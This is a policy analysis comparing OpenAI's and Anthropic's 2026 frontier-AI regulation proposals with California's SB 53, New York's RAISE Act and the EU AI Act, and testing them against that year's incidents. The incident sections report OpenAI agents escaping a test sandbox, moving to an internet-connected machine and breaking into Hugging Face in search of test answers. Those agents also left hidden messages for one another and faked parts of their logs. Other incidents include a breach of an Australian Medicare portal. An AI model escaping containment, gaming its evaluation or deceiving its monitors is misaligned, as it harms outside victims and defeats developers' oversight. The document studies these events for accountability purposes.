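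The proposal would have required Anthropic to do very little that it wasn't already doing. Anthropic compared the required framework to its own existing policy and noted that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft had similar ones. A covered company could no longer have dropped its framework quietly, but it would have certified its own compliance, with no outside check.

Amodei had asked the Senate for more than this two years earlier, when the models were much weaker. The request probably shrank because of politics, since growing evidence of danger would be a reason to ask for more. Amodei more or less conceded this in June 2026 when he explained why Anthropic had settled for transparency.

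### Two frameworks, eight days apart

In May 2026 Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, was still saying that AI companies needed "light regs", according to Axios' *Reimagining government + business + AI* (2026). On June 2 OpenAI published a much fuller plan, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), which asks Congress to build on three state measures, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. Under what OpenAI calls "reverse federalism", the states first agree on a common approach, then Congress adopts it nationally and preempts state laws on the same frontier risks.

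Under the plan, OpenAI would have to evaluate its models for severe risks, publish a safety framework, report serious incidents, secure its model weights (the trained parameters) and pay an outside firm for a yearly audit. The most capable models would also need a pre-release evaluation by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing centre. CAISI could recommend changes but could not approve or block a release. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty.

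In a line-by-line commentary that shares the plan's title, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, Khan (2026) identifies the deadline as the weak point. If CAISI has the staff to evaluate only four models in a given period and developers submit ten, they can release the other six unevaluated, so the rule constrains developers least when the agency is busiest. Khan suggests giving the agency a limited extension when it runs late. She also worries that Congress could override the state laws in a day, while CAISI would need years to develop the tests that are supposed to replace them, and nobody yet has an agreed way to measure some of the risks.

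OpenAI wants CAISI to develop those measurements with the developers, and Khan considers this the most durable source of influence in the plan. If the industry shapes the benchmark that determines which models count as dangerous, it shapes what the law does in practice, however neutral the statute is. This would be information capture, and it could happen even if OpenAI's staff gave only honest advice.

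The plan was also weaker than what Altman had described to the Senate in 2023, because it included no blocking power. In the three years between the two, OpenAI had kept building models that it considered increasingly dangerous.

Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework (2026), published eight days later, keeps the disclosure rules from 2025 and adds a risk report every six months. The report would have to let an outsider reach roughly the same conclusion about the level of risk as someone who had seen all the company's information, which would be hard to do with a vague document. The developer would also have to give an independent evaluator its unredacted reports and access to its most capable models, and the evaluator would publish a review that includes any disagreements. Fines for skipping tests or failing to report incidents would rise with a company's global revenue.

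Anthropic also wanted the government to be able to "block or deter" dangerous models, but it offered a menu of ways to do this and said that legislators could start with a lighter one. In the version it describes most fully, an agency could act in four situations:

- the developer hasn't completed and published the required reports or evaluation;
- the evaluator wasn't qualified or disinterested;
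- the evaluator lacked time or access;
- the developer's own assessment, or the evaluator's, found a significant risk of catastrophe even with safeguards in place.

The agency could then seek fines, a ban on further releases or, in extreme cases, limits on a model already in use. One optional safeguard would stop the agency from acting on its own assessment of the risk. Under this option, if the developer and a qualified evaluator both called a model safe, government scientists who disagreed would have no grounds to block it. Anthropic presents this as protection against officials abusing their power, which is a reasonable fear, but it would also move the most important judgement from the government to the evaluator.

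The rules would apply to a developer that trains models with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations and either earns over $500 million a year from AI or spends over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) relays the complaint that draft legislation Anthropic circulated in Congress uses the same computing threshold, which is about one percent of what today's leading models need and a tenth of the threshold in the California and New York laws. The complaint leaves out the financial test in the published framework, which would exempt a startup with $200 million in revenue and $300 million in research spending, regardless of the size of its models. The computing threshold therefore matters much less than whether the draft legislation keeps the financial test.

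An incident in July exposed a gap in both plans. Over four days, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. OpenAI's plan called for reporting of incidents "involving deployed models", and a model still in testing arguably isn't deployed. Anthropic's definition covered loss of control that causes death or injury, and nobody was hurt. It also covered models that deceive their developer to get around its controls. That part might have applied, but a company lawyer could have argued otherwise. Both companies wrote their definitions before they had seen an incident of this kind, and an early rule from Congress would probably have had the same problem.

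### OpenAI changes its position

In mid-July OpenAI was still trying to limit state AI rules. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, Lehane (2026) asked states to keep to risk disclosure, incident reports and audits, and warned that going beyond these core elements risked "policy creep". He also thought states should leave highly technical reviews to federal experts.

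By late August OpenAI was asking California to strengthen SB 53, which it had opposed before its own models attacked Hugging Face (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). On September 9 Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, called for mandatory national safety requirements based on what models can do, and promised to support state legislation until Congress acted. NDTV's *In Shift, OpenAI Calls For US Regulations On Most Powerful AI Models* reported that the company now considered voluntary commitments inadequate and acknowledged that it had earlier declined to endorse some of these measures.

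The September request also included "pre-deployment evaluation gates", according to Stanciuc's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (2026). This would be a large change from June if somebody could block a model's release. But OpenAI backed no particular federal bill, and Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reglas federales obligatorias para la seguridad de la IA avanzada* (2026) notes that Congress would still have to decide what authority the evaluators would have.

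OpenAI also endorsed four California bills, some of which it had lobbied against. As Diario TI describes them, they would have rather different effects on the company:

- SB 813 has the state write criteria for approving independent AI evaluators, but doesn't require any developer to hire one.
- AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors. From 2029, only registered auditors may carry out the audits it covers.
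- AB 1864 requires makers and suppliers of synthetic DNA to screen for dangerous sequences.
- SB 1119 requires risk assessments and independent child-safety audits from operators of companion chatbots.

Of the four bills OpenAI endorsed, only SB 1119 directly imposes a new audit on a company that runs a chatbot. All four had already passed the legislature when OpenAI announced its support, and Governor Newsom signed two of them that day. He signed SB 1119 the next day, according to Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation*. Public support at that stage is useful to a governor who might be hesitating, but it is weaker evidence that OpenAI had changed its position than support in committee would have been.

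### A speed limit

In September, three days after Lehane's essay, Amodei published one that moved the argument from which models companies may release to how fast they may build them. He gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because companies were using it to build its own successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement. The second was that the Hugging Face incident had shown what a swarm of misaligned agents would do, and he feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet.

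Besides embedded evaluators, the essay proposed that companies in democracies share common standards and limits on the pace of progress. It also proposed trying to coordinate with China. LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* summarises Amodei's approach to China as tighter export controls on chips, combined with a deal that would include testing models before release and limiting recursive self-improvement.

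On November 30 Amodei turned this into an outline for legislation based on five principles, which Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* and Hot Air both describe. Developers would have to assess risks before training a frontier model, using it internally or releasing it. Government agencies or licensed private bodies would test models and audit developers, and the government could block a model's internal use or release. Developers would have to accept embedded evaluators. An agency would set capability thresholds and stop companies from training or deploying models that crossed one without adequate safety and security.

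The remaining principle is the 60-to-90-day wait before a company may use a new model to develop others. It would apply only to significantly more capable models, and the agency could lengthen it. Safety and security work would probably be exempt. Amodei thinks human researchers need time to study each new model before a company uses it to build the next.

How much research a company loses by waiting depends on how much better the new model is, because the company can keep using the old one. Suppose the old model lets a company do research at 1.8 times the speed of unaided humans and the new one would raise that to 2. During a 90-day wait, the company does 162 days' worth of unaided work instead of 180. It could make up the missing 18 days' worth in nine days with the new model. If the new model would instead triple the old speed, to 5.4, the company falls behind by 324 days' worth of work,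 which would take 60 days to make up. The rule therefore sets a company back only a little when progress is gradual and a great deal when it is explosive. That is good design, but it also means that a developer who expects gradual progress gives up fairly little by proposing the rule.

*Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*, in The Straits Times, reports that Anthropic itself will wait only 14 days, far less than Amodei wants the law to require. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers this hopelessly inadequate. He assumes, optimistically in his view, that six more generations of models separate the start of full self-improvement from dangerous capability. Six waits of 14 days would add 12 weeks, while the statutory version would add 12 to 18 months. The gap suggests that we should expect little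 pacing without a law, though it doesn't show bad faith, since a company gains little by slowing down alone.

### Liability and state law

Anthropic wrote in its June framework that complying with a federal regime should give a developer no immunity, safe harbour or presumption against liability under state law. Three months later, critics remarked that the September essay did not mention liability. Since Anthropic had already taken a position in June, the similar passages in the November essay were not a concession to those critics, and they are stronger evidence against capture than if Amodei had written them only in reply.

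In November, in a passage that Mowshowitz reproduces, Amodei wrote that companies should be responsible for harm "when they fail to exercise reasonable care", with responsibility apportioned by fault. This describes negligence and would not extend to strict liability, under which a company pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. Amodei presents his formula as a description of existing law and says he wants to keep existing product liability rules, but parts of those rules are stricter than negligence, so a bill would have to specify which standard he means.

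OpenAI's commitment is looser. Its June plan would "preserve accountability for severe harms" and avoid "blanket safe harbors". Khan objects that liability usually depends on how a company behaved, not how bad the damage was, and that OpenAI doesn't specify whether following the rules would count as evidence of due care. The plan's wording would also allow a narrower safe harbour.

The companies differ most clearly on preemption. OpenAI wants a federal law to replace state laws on frontier safety but would leave states free to act on other matters, such as child protection. In June, Anthropic would accept preemption only if the federal law was at least as strong as Anthropic's own framework, and only for the specific functions that law took over. By November, its CEO, Amodei, wanted federal law to be "primarily" a floor (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails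 in new essay*), which would leave states somewhat more room to set their own rules.

| Proposal | Disclosure | Outside audit | Power to block | Liability for harm | Preemption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2025 | Safety framework and system cards | None; developers certify themselves | None | No provision, but lying about compliance becomes illegal | No provision |
| OpenAI, June 2026 | Safety framework, transparency reports, incident reports | Yearly audit, plus a CAISI evaluation of the most capable models | None; CAISI only recommends | No "blanket" safe harbour | Yes, for state laws on frontier safety |
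| Anthropic, June 2026 | The 2025 items, plus six-monthly risk reports and incident reports | Independent evaluator with a published review | Several options, mostly for released models | No safe harbour for compliance | Only by an equally strong federal law, and narrowly |
| Amodei, November 2026 | Risk assessments before training, internal use and release | Government or licensed testers, plus embedded evaluators | Yes, including training and internal use | Existing tort law stays; compliance is no shield | Federal law mainly a floor |

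### The rest of the industry

AI Central's *A Look At The Facts* reports that Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis called for a body like FINRA to test powerful AI systems before release, at a G20 technology meeting around the start of September. FINRA is a private organisation that polices American stockbrokers, who must join and fund it, and a federal agency supervises it. His proposal therefore falls between self-regulation and a new agency. The governments at the meeting endorsed principles that discourage new AI regulators, so Hassabis was asking for more regulation than they had just agreed to. However, a body funded by the industry would need strong federal supervision to stay independent.

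Musk had endorsed the direction of the September essay. Common Dreams mentions proposals from OpenAI, xAI, Google and Microsoft, but judges Amodei's to be more detailed than any of them, with more explicit limits. Meta has been the most resistant of the large developers. In July 2025 it refused to sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the law it was meant to implement.

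Among the investors who oppose these plans, Marc Andreessen's firm, Andreessen Horowitz, has long argued that the law should punish harmful uses of AI and not regulate how models are developed. Sacks relies on product liability and on the companies' ability to slow themselves down. Both approaches take effect only once somebody has done harm or has good reason to fear a lawsuit. That works tolerably well for fraud or a faulty product, but much less well for a catastrophe whose damages would exceed the developer's assets. The company couldn't pay the full damages, so it has too little reason to prevent the worst outcomes.

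### What the proposals would cost, and why they changed

The simplest way to estimate how much a proposal would burden the company behind it is to compare it with what that company already does. Anthropic already publishes risk reports and has embedded evaluators, so a law requiring both would mostly burden companies that don't. The 60-to-90-day wait, the power to block internal use and the continued exposure to lawsuits would all place new burdens on Anthropic. The yearly audit and the CAISI evaluation would impose real obligations on OpenAI, but neither could stop a release.

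These plans leave out a good deal of regulation. Khan notes that OpenAI's definition of safety covers catastrophic risks but omits privacy, discrimination, fraud and lost jobs, where rules would impose steady costs on a company selling everyday products. Anthropic's framework is similarly narrow, covering four categories of catastrophic risk. Both companies would let states legislate on at least some of these other issues, and there are good reasons to give catastrophes their own law. But a legislator who relied only on the companies' lists would miss most of the harms that people already complain about.

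OpenAI changed its position after its own agents attacked another company, which was both new evidence about the technology and a public embarrassment that put pressure on the company. If the evidence had been the main reason, OpenAI would be expected to want rules for models that a company is still testing or using internally, because the failure occurred there. Its June plan had partly covered this before the incident by including periodic outside assessments of internal systems. OpenAI's endorsement of bills that had already passed fits the pressure explanation better. *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI's president was helping to fund a political group that wanted to preempt state AI laws, which also fits that explanation better.

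Anthropic's June proposal is easier to attribute to evidence than the November proposal. It came before the Hugging Face incident and the public alarm of September, and Amodei tied it to the capabilities of one of the company's own models. By November, every plausible motive favored making a proposal. The November proposal came after an election, with power in Washington about to shift, and less than two weeks after Anthropic's stock market debut.

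Dave Karpf, who studies technology and politics, thinks the companies' commercial standing explains more about their proposals than they admit. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he accepts that Amodei is sincere but argues that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic, which was winning the race when Amodei made them, and that he would revise them if they got in the company's way. Karpf adds that Amodei was not worried enough to delay going public. He also doubts that evaluators would stay independent if they worked inside Anthropic without government backing.

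Anthropic wasn't protecting a lead when Amodei asked the Senate for compulsory testing and auditing in 2023, because OpenAI was well ahead. But he began asking for a speed limit after Anthropic had taken the lead. In his September essay, he wrote that slowing down had made little sense in 2023 because models then were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones. That explanation is plausible, but a speed limit could still favor Anthropic. If every company waits equally long after each new model, the leader has a good chance of staying in front. Chinese developers, whom an American law wouldn't bind, are the main threat to that advantage.

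Karpf overstates his case when he says Amodei wants the public to trust the industry to regulate itself. The June framework included an agency, fines and some power to block models, and in November Amodei wrote that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution. But Karpf mainly objects to letting the industry shape its own regulation, even when its leaders mean well, and an early start doesn't address that objection.

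Amodei considers a halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable, so his outline for Congress doesn't include one. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill that would ban AI too powerful for humans to control, and Casar responded to the November essay by writing that blog posts are nice but laws are better. The ban may well be a bad idea. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the AI companies who shares the sponsors' fears, considers a permanent ban too broad and would prefer a regulated pause under an independent safety authority. Neither company's plan includes that pause, so a Congress that worked only from their drafts wouldn't debate it.

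## What do the transparency laws require, and what have they revealed?

Congress has adopted none of these proposals, but disclosure rules close to the ones Anthropic described in 2025 are already law in two states and the European Union. California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026, and New York's RAISE Act follows a year later. The European Union has been able to enforce its rules for general-purpose models since August 2026. The laws faced a hard test that summer, when AI agents from several companies broke into other organisations' computers. The public learned about the break-ins from the companies, a victim and reporters, but these laws had required very little of that disclosure.

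### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) puts most of its duties on large frontier developers. Each must publish a safety framework covering ten topics, including how it decides that a model has become dangerous, how it uses outside testers and how it manages the risks of using its models internally. If it materially changes the framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. When it releases a model, it must also publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments, which can be in a system card.

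SB 53 doesn't define what makes a framework good. A developer has to describe its approach to outside testing, but could arguably comply by writing that it does very little. Stanford Law School's *California's “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) concludes that the law provides only "disclosure of intentions", without verified compliance. That describes the documents fairly but slightly understates the law, since a large developer can be liable for a penalty if it doesn't follow its own framework or makes a materially false statement about it.

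The more sensitive material goes to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services. Large developers send it summaries of the risks from their internal use of models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they choose. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to it. Both kinds of report are exempt from California's public records law. From January 2027, the agency must give the legislature and the governor an anonymised, aggregated summary of the incidents each year.

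Developers may also redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, security or public safety. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, and keep the unredacted version for five years. The law doesn't require them to routinely show that version to anyone.

SB 53's whistleblower protections are strong but cover few people. They apply to employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, who may report to the attorney general, a federal authority or someone inside the company with the power to act. If an employee shows that reporting contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Employees without these safety responsibilities have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, and SB 53 doesn't protect any employee for going to a newspaper.

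Only the attorney general can seek civil penalties, which are capped at $1 million per violation. The law's definition of a large developer requires at least $500 million in annual revenue, so the maximum penalty per violation is no more than 0.2 percent of a year's revenue for any company that meets the definition.

### New York, Illinois and Europe

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after the legislature agreed to bring it closer to California's law. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that Hochul thought the original bill imposed broad duties without enough detail. She signed the amended version on March 27, 2026. It requires the same frameworks and transparency reports as California's law and uses the same definition of catastrophic risk, according to Morrison Foerster's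 *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

The main differences are in how New York will run the system. Developers will have 72 hours to report an incident, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will be able to write rules. That power could matter more than the shorter deadline, because the office can clarify a vague duty without waiting for the legislature. It also gives companies another place to lobby. The office will share enforcement with the state attorney general, according to Davis Polk. AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments* lists protection for employees who report safety concerns among the act's provisions.

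Ziosi (2026) notes in *Trust but Verify* that California's law has also inspired a similar framework in Illinois. Ziosi and a dozen co-authors wrote the report to guide officials putting such laws into practice. One co-author has since joined California's Office of Emergency Services and another has joined Anthropic. Moves like these between institutions raise concerns about cultural capture.

The European Union's AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model to document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the content used in training. Providers of the most advanced models must also address risks of large-scale harm, including cyberattacks and loss of control, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). They must report serious incidents to the AI Office, the European Commission's regulator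 for these models.

A voluntary Code of Practice explains how providers can meet these duties. Companies that sign it send the AI Office a safety framework and a report on each model, but must publish summaries of them only where doing so would help assess or reduce the risk. The European public therefore gets more information about training data than the Californian public does, but has a weaker right to safety information. The regulator gets more information and power in Europe, where it can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, order corrections and impose fines.

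| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | European Union (AI Act and code) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect in January 2027 | Enforceable since August 2026 |
| Deadline for an incident report | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the code; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach |
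| Who receives it | Office of Emergency Services | Department of Financial Services | AI Office |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat violation | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| Enforcer | Attorney general | New state office and attorney general | AI Office |

For a company with $10 billion in annual revenue, the European maximum would be $300 million.

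A company whose servers an AI model has attacked has no obvious channel for complaint in the EU unless it also builds on that model. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) describes three channels. Insiders can report anonymously through a secure inbox, and companies that build products on another company's model can complain about its provider. The third is a tool for the general public, but it doesn't cover the duties of general-purpose model providers.

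### One incident under SB 53

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 shows how the California law works in practice. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack and had switched off their usual safety filters. According to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, the models found a previously unknown flaw in the one service that connected their test environment to the outside. They moved through OpenAI's research network to a machine with internet access, then broke into Hugging Face because they inferred that it might hold the test answers.

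OpenAI is plainly a frontier developer, so it had to report the attack if it was a "critical safety incident". The statute recognises four kinds:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights that results in death or bodily injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised, where catastrophic means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident;
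- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury;
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

Nobody died or was injured, and there was no sign of damage on the scale of $1 billion, so deception is the only remaining criterion. The statute excludes deception only during an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", and OpenAI had designed its evaluation to elicit hacking, which isn't the same as deceiving OpenAI. The exclusion is therefore narrower than KQED described when it reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

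There was some evidence of deception. The agents left one another secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs, according to Mission Local's summary of an outside investigation by METR and Redwood Research. About 1,200 agents found the hidden message board and 700 joined the attack. At an Assembly hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services testified that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. He may have been right, since the statute requires a report only if the deception also shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe, and it doesn't explain how to judge that. But less evidence was public when he testified, because the investigators didn't publish their findings until late August.

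If the attack had qualified, OpenAI would have had 15 days from discovering it to tell the agency when it happened, why it qualified and whether it involved internal use, along with a "short and plain statement" of what happened. If OpenAI had discovered it on July 20, the report would have been due on August 4. The agency would have reviewed the report and could have passed it to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies. Everyone else would have had to wait until 2027 to read about it in an anonymised summary.

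Hugging Face published an account of the intrusion on July 16, and OpenAI admitted responsibility on July 21. The public learned more, and much sooner, than it would have from the incident reports required under SB 53. A reporting duty is still useful when a company wants to keep an incident quiet, but under SB 53 it mainly benefits officials.

The reporting deadline also depends on the developer noticing the incident. Hugging Face detected and stopped the attack days before OpenAI traced it to its own test. The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI had ignored or missed signs of escaped agents for weeks. A company that monitors its models badly will discover fewer incidents and have to report fewer. SB 53 sets no minimum standard for monitoring, so the attorney general would have to show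 that the company broke a promise in its own framework.

### The compliance record

The first prominent complaint under SB 53 concerned such a promise. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI had rated the model's cybersecurity capability as "high". The Midas Project argued that OpenAI's framework therefore required safeguards to stop the model from acting on its own against its developer's wishes, and that OpenAI had released it without them. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require those safeguards only for models that could also work autonomously for long periods. It said it didn't believe this model could.

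The dispute was over the meaning of a sentence OpenAI had written. The complaint was possible only because the framework was public and binding, which counts in the law's favour. But the attorney general announced no action on it, and by early December he had announced no penalty against any company under SB 53.

Publishing the frameworks seems to have been easy for companies that already had them. Anthropic released its compliance framework before the law took effect and wrote that much of the framework had evolved from practices the company had followed for years. The legislature described such frameworks in the bill's findings as an existing industry practice that some developers followed inadequately. Anthropic valued the law mainly because it would stop companies from quietly abandoning their commitments.

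That benefit has a loophole. Anthropic keeps its older Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate, voluntary document, which may go beyond the compliance framework SB 53 requires or differ from it. The state can fine Anthropic for failing to follow the compliance framework, but not simply for failing to follow the voluntary policy, although a materially false statement about either could be illegal. A company can also weaken its compliance framework if it publishes its reasons, so SB 53 makes some retreats more visible but doesn't prevent them. KQED reports that the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause development near certain red lines.

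Officials have had trouble telling whether companies comply. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the August hearing, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying". The number of incident reports wasn't public, and the first official summary wasn't due until January 2027. If that summary shows no incidents, readers won't know whether nothing serious happened, the definitions were too narrow or someone failed to report an incident.

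In the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, companies were most secretive about training data, computing power and their models' effects after release. SB 53 doesn't require them to publish information about training data or computing power, and it covers effects after release mostly through confidential reports, so a company could comply fully and still score badly. The index came out in December 2025, just before the law took effect, so it is a useful baseline but can't show what the law has achieved.

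Training data is one of the areas where AI companies are most secretive, so Europe's training-data summaries are the part of these laws most likely to tell the public something new. The clearest sign of noncompliance also involves these summaries. In August, the AI Office sent requests to more than 30 companies that had neither published a detailed summary nor joined its informal talks on compliance, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

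### Regulators ask questions

The AI Office sent another set of requests at the same time, about security, outside evaluation and how developers monitor models in use. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first requests to August 24, while Mondaq gives August 29. OpenAI and Anthropic received questions about their agents' attacks on outside organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), citing a Euronews report, adds that the office had already received documents volunteered by the companies and found them insufficient.

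This is the best example so far of a regulator using one of the new laws to ask for more than the companies chose to release. The answers went to the regulator, though, and the law may not cover these incidents. Constantin (2026) reports in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that lawyers dispute its scope. The AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. The attack on Hugging Face happened during a test, but it involved both GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable model that OpenAI had not yet released, so the exemption may apply to only part of it.

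Hennis (2026) reports in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* that OpenAI nevertheless filed a serious incident report with the EU. This is the closest the record comes to an incident disclosed under one of these laws. But OpenAI had already told the public about the attack, and a company unsure whether it must report has good reason to do so when fines can reach 3 percent of turnover.

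California had to rely on older powers. By the end of September, Attorney General Rob Bonta had opened an investigation and served OpenAI with a subpoena that also covered other cybersecurity incidents (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). He sued on November 16. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* quotes him calling the attack "only one of 80 known incidents". The complaint's title page cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws but not SB 53, though the unfair competition law can also cover violations of other statutes.

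California wants a court to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). That could cost OpenAI far more than a $1 million penalty. The lawsuit also supports Dickinson's argument for relying on old, general law, since nuisance law needed no definition of a critical safety incident. But the state sued four months after the attack, and a court still has to decide whether its claims have merit.

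According to the state, even the subpoena produced little. The complaint, quoted in The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*, describes OpenAI's response as blog posts, "a smattering of publicly available information" and redacted copies of messages. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that OpenAI hadn't answered detailed questions about the incidents, so their full scope was unknown. OpenAI says it has cooperated and published detailed findings, and that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified.

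OpenAI has a point, and it exposes a weakness of voluntary disclosure. When KQED looked for similar cases in July, only OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly disclosed containment failures. Their competitors may have had none, or may have kept quiet. Other companies watching what happened to OpenAI will see that a detailed disclosure supplies material for a lawsuit. This is a strong argument for making disclosure compulsory, because companies would no longer gain an advantage by staying silent if the rule applied to everyone.

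In August, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to incidents during training and evaluation (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). That change would close the most obvious gap. In September, Governor Newsom ordered state agencies to develop AI safety rules (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*). Ziosi's November report still listed fuller reporting of serious incidents among the things California needed to fix.

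### How the incidents became public

Hugging Face disclosed its own break-in, and OpenAI's admission followed. On July 30 Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached real organisations during cybersecurity tests, because a configuration mistake had left the test environments connected to the internet. Meta later publicised an incident of its own. In September an OpenAI review found unexpected activity on websites of the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. Reuters found that in May OpenAI agents had hijacked a German website.

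No transparency law forced the companies to publish their disclosures, but most came after a victim had exposed the problem and while legislators and prosecutors were asking questions. The companies also controlled how much outsiders could check. METR and Redwood could investigate OpenAI's agents only because OpenAI gave them access, and Mission Local reports that they agreed not to examine how well the company had responded. They looked at 18 days of activity beginning on June 26, although OpenAI had detected irregularities in May.

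The break-in at an Australian Medicare portal is a better test of disclosure than the Hugging Face case, because here the victim didn't announce the breach first. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent got into the portal, which holds data from the country's public health insurance system. The government didn't learn of it until September. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, November 2026) reported that the prime minister considered the direct effects minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

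SB 53 would probably not have required a report. The known effects included no deaths or injuries and were far below the threshold for a catastrophe. Unauthorised access to health records isn't a separate category of reportable incident, so OpenAI would have had to report the breach only if the agent had also deceived the company in the way the statute describes. New York's law wasn't in force, and it uses the same definition of catastrophic risk as California's. The EU's rules might have covered the breach if it counted as a serious incident, but the report would have gone to EU officials in Brussels.

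A 15-day deadline would also have had no effect until OpenAI knew what its agent had done. If the company found the breach only when it reviewed old activity after the Hugging Face attack, much of the delay came from poor monitoring, and a stricter reporting rule alone wouldn't have shortened that part. If it found out earlier, a deadline could have shortened the Australians' wait by weeks or months.

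SB 53 would not have required anyone to warn Australia, even if the breach had met California's definition. The law requires a developer to report to the Office of Emergency Services, but not to tell the organisation its model attacked. It lists the bodies with which state officials may share the report, and foreign governments aren't among them. Data-breach laws usually require the organisation that held the data to notify the people affected, but it can't notify anyone of a breach it doesn't know about. The developer may be the only one with logs showing what its agent did, so a duty to notify the victim promptly would have helped Australia more than another confidential report to California officials.

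## Do the rules that leading companies ask for keep competitors out?

Some critics object to laws like SB 53 because they cost OpenAI or Anthropic very little. A company earning tens of billions of dollars a year can hire whatever lawyers, testers and auditors a law requires, but a startup with forty engineers may not be able to. If so, a rule that costs the company proposing it little can still protect that company from potential competitors.

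Sacks has been making this charge since at least October 2025, when he was the White House's AI adviser. Pietsch (2025), in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*, quotes his claim that Anthropic was pursuing "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy" and had set off a frenzy of state regulation that was damaging startups. In March 2026 he objected to what he called a permissioning regime, in which companies would need Washington's approval to release models or sell chips. MRC Free Speech America's *David Sacks Calls Out Anthropic’s Regulatory Plot* (2026) reports that he allowed that Anthropic's motive might be ideological, but a barrier to entry keeps competitors out whatever the motive behind it. By August he was calling the idea "a DMV for AI", after the offices where Americans wait for driving licences. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei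 wants a ‘DMV for AI’*, reports that he predicted long queues of models awaiting tests.

Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two federal antitrust agencies, made a similar accusation on September 15. The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* quotes him saying that AI companies wanted "barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge". He named no company and said he was giving a personal opinion. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of Cohere, a smaller Canadian developer, complained that Silicon Valley incumbents were shaping the rules.

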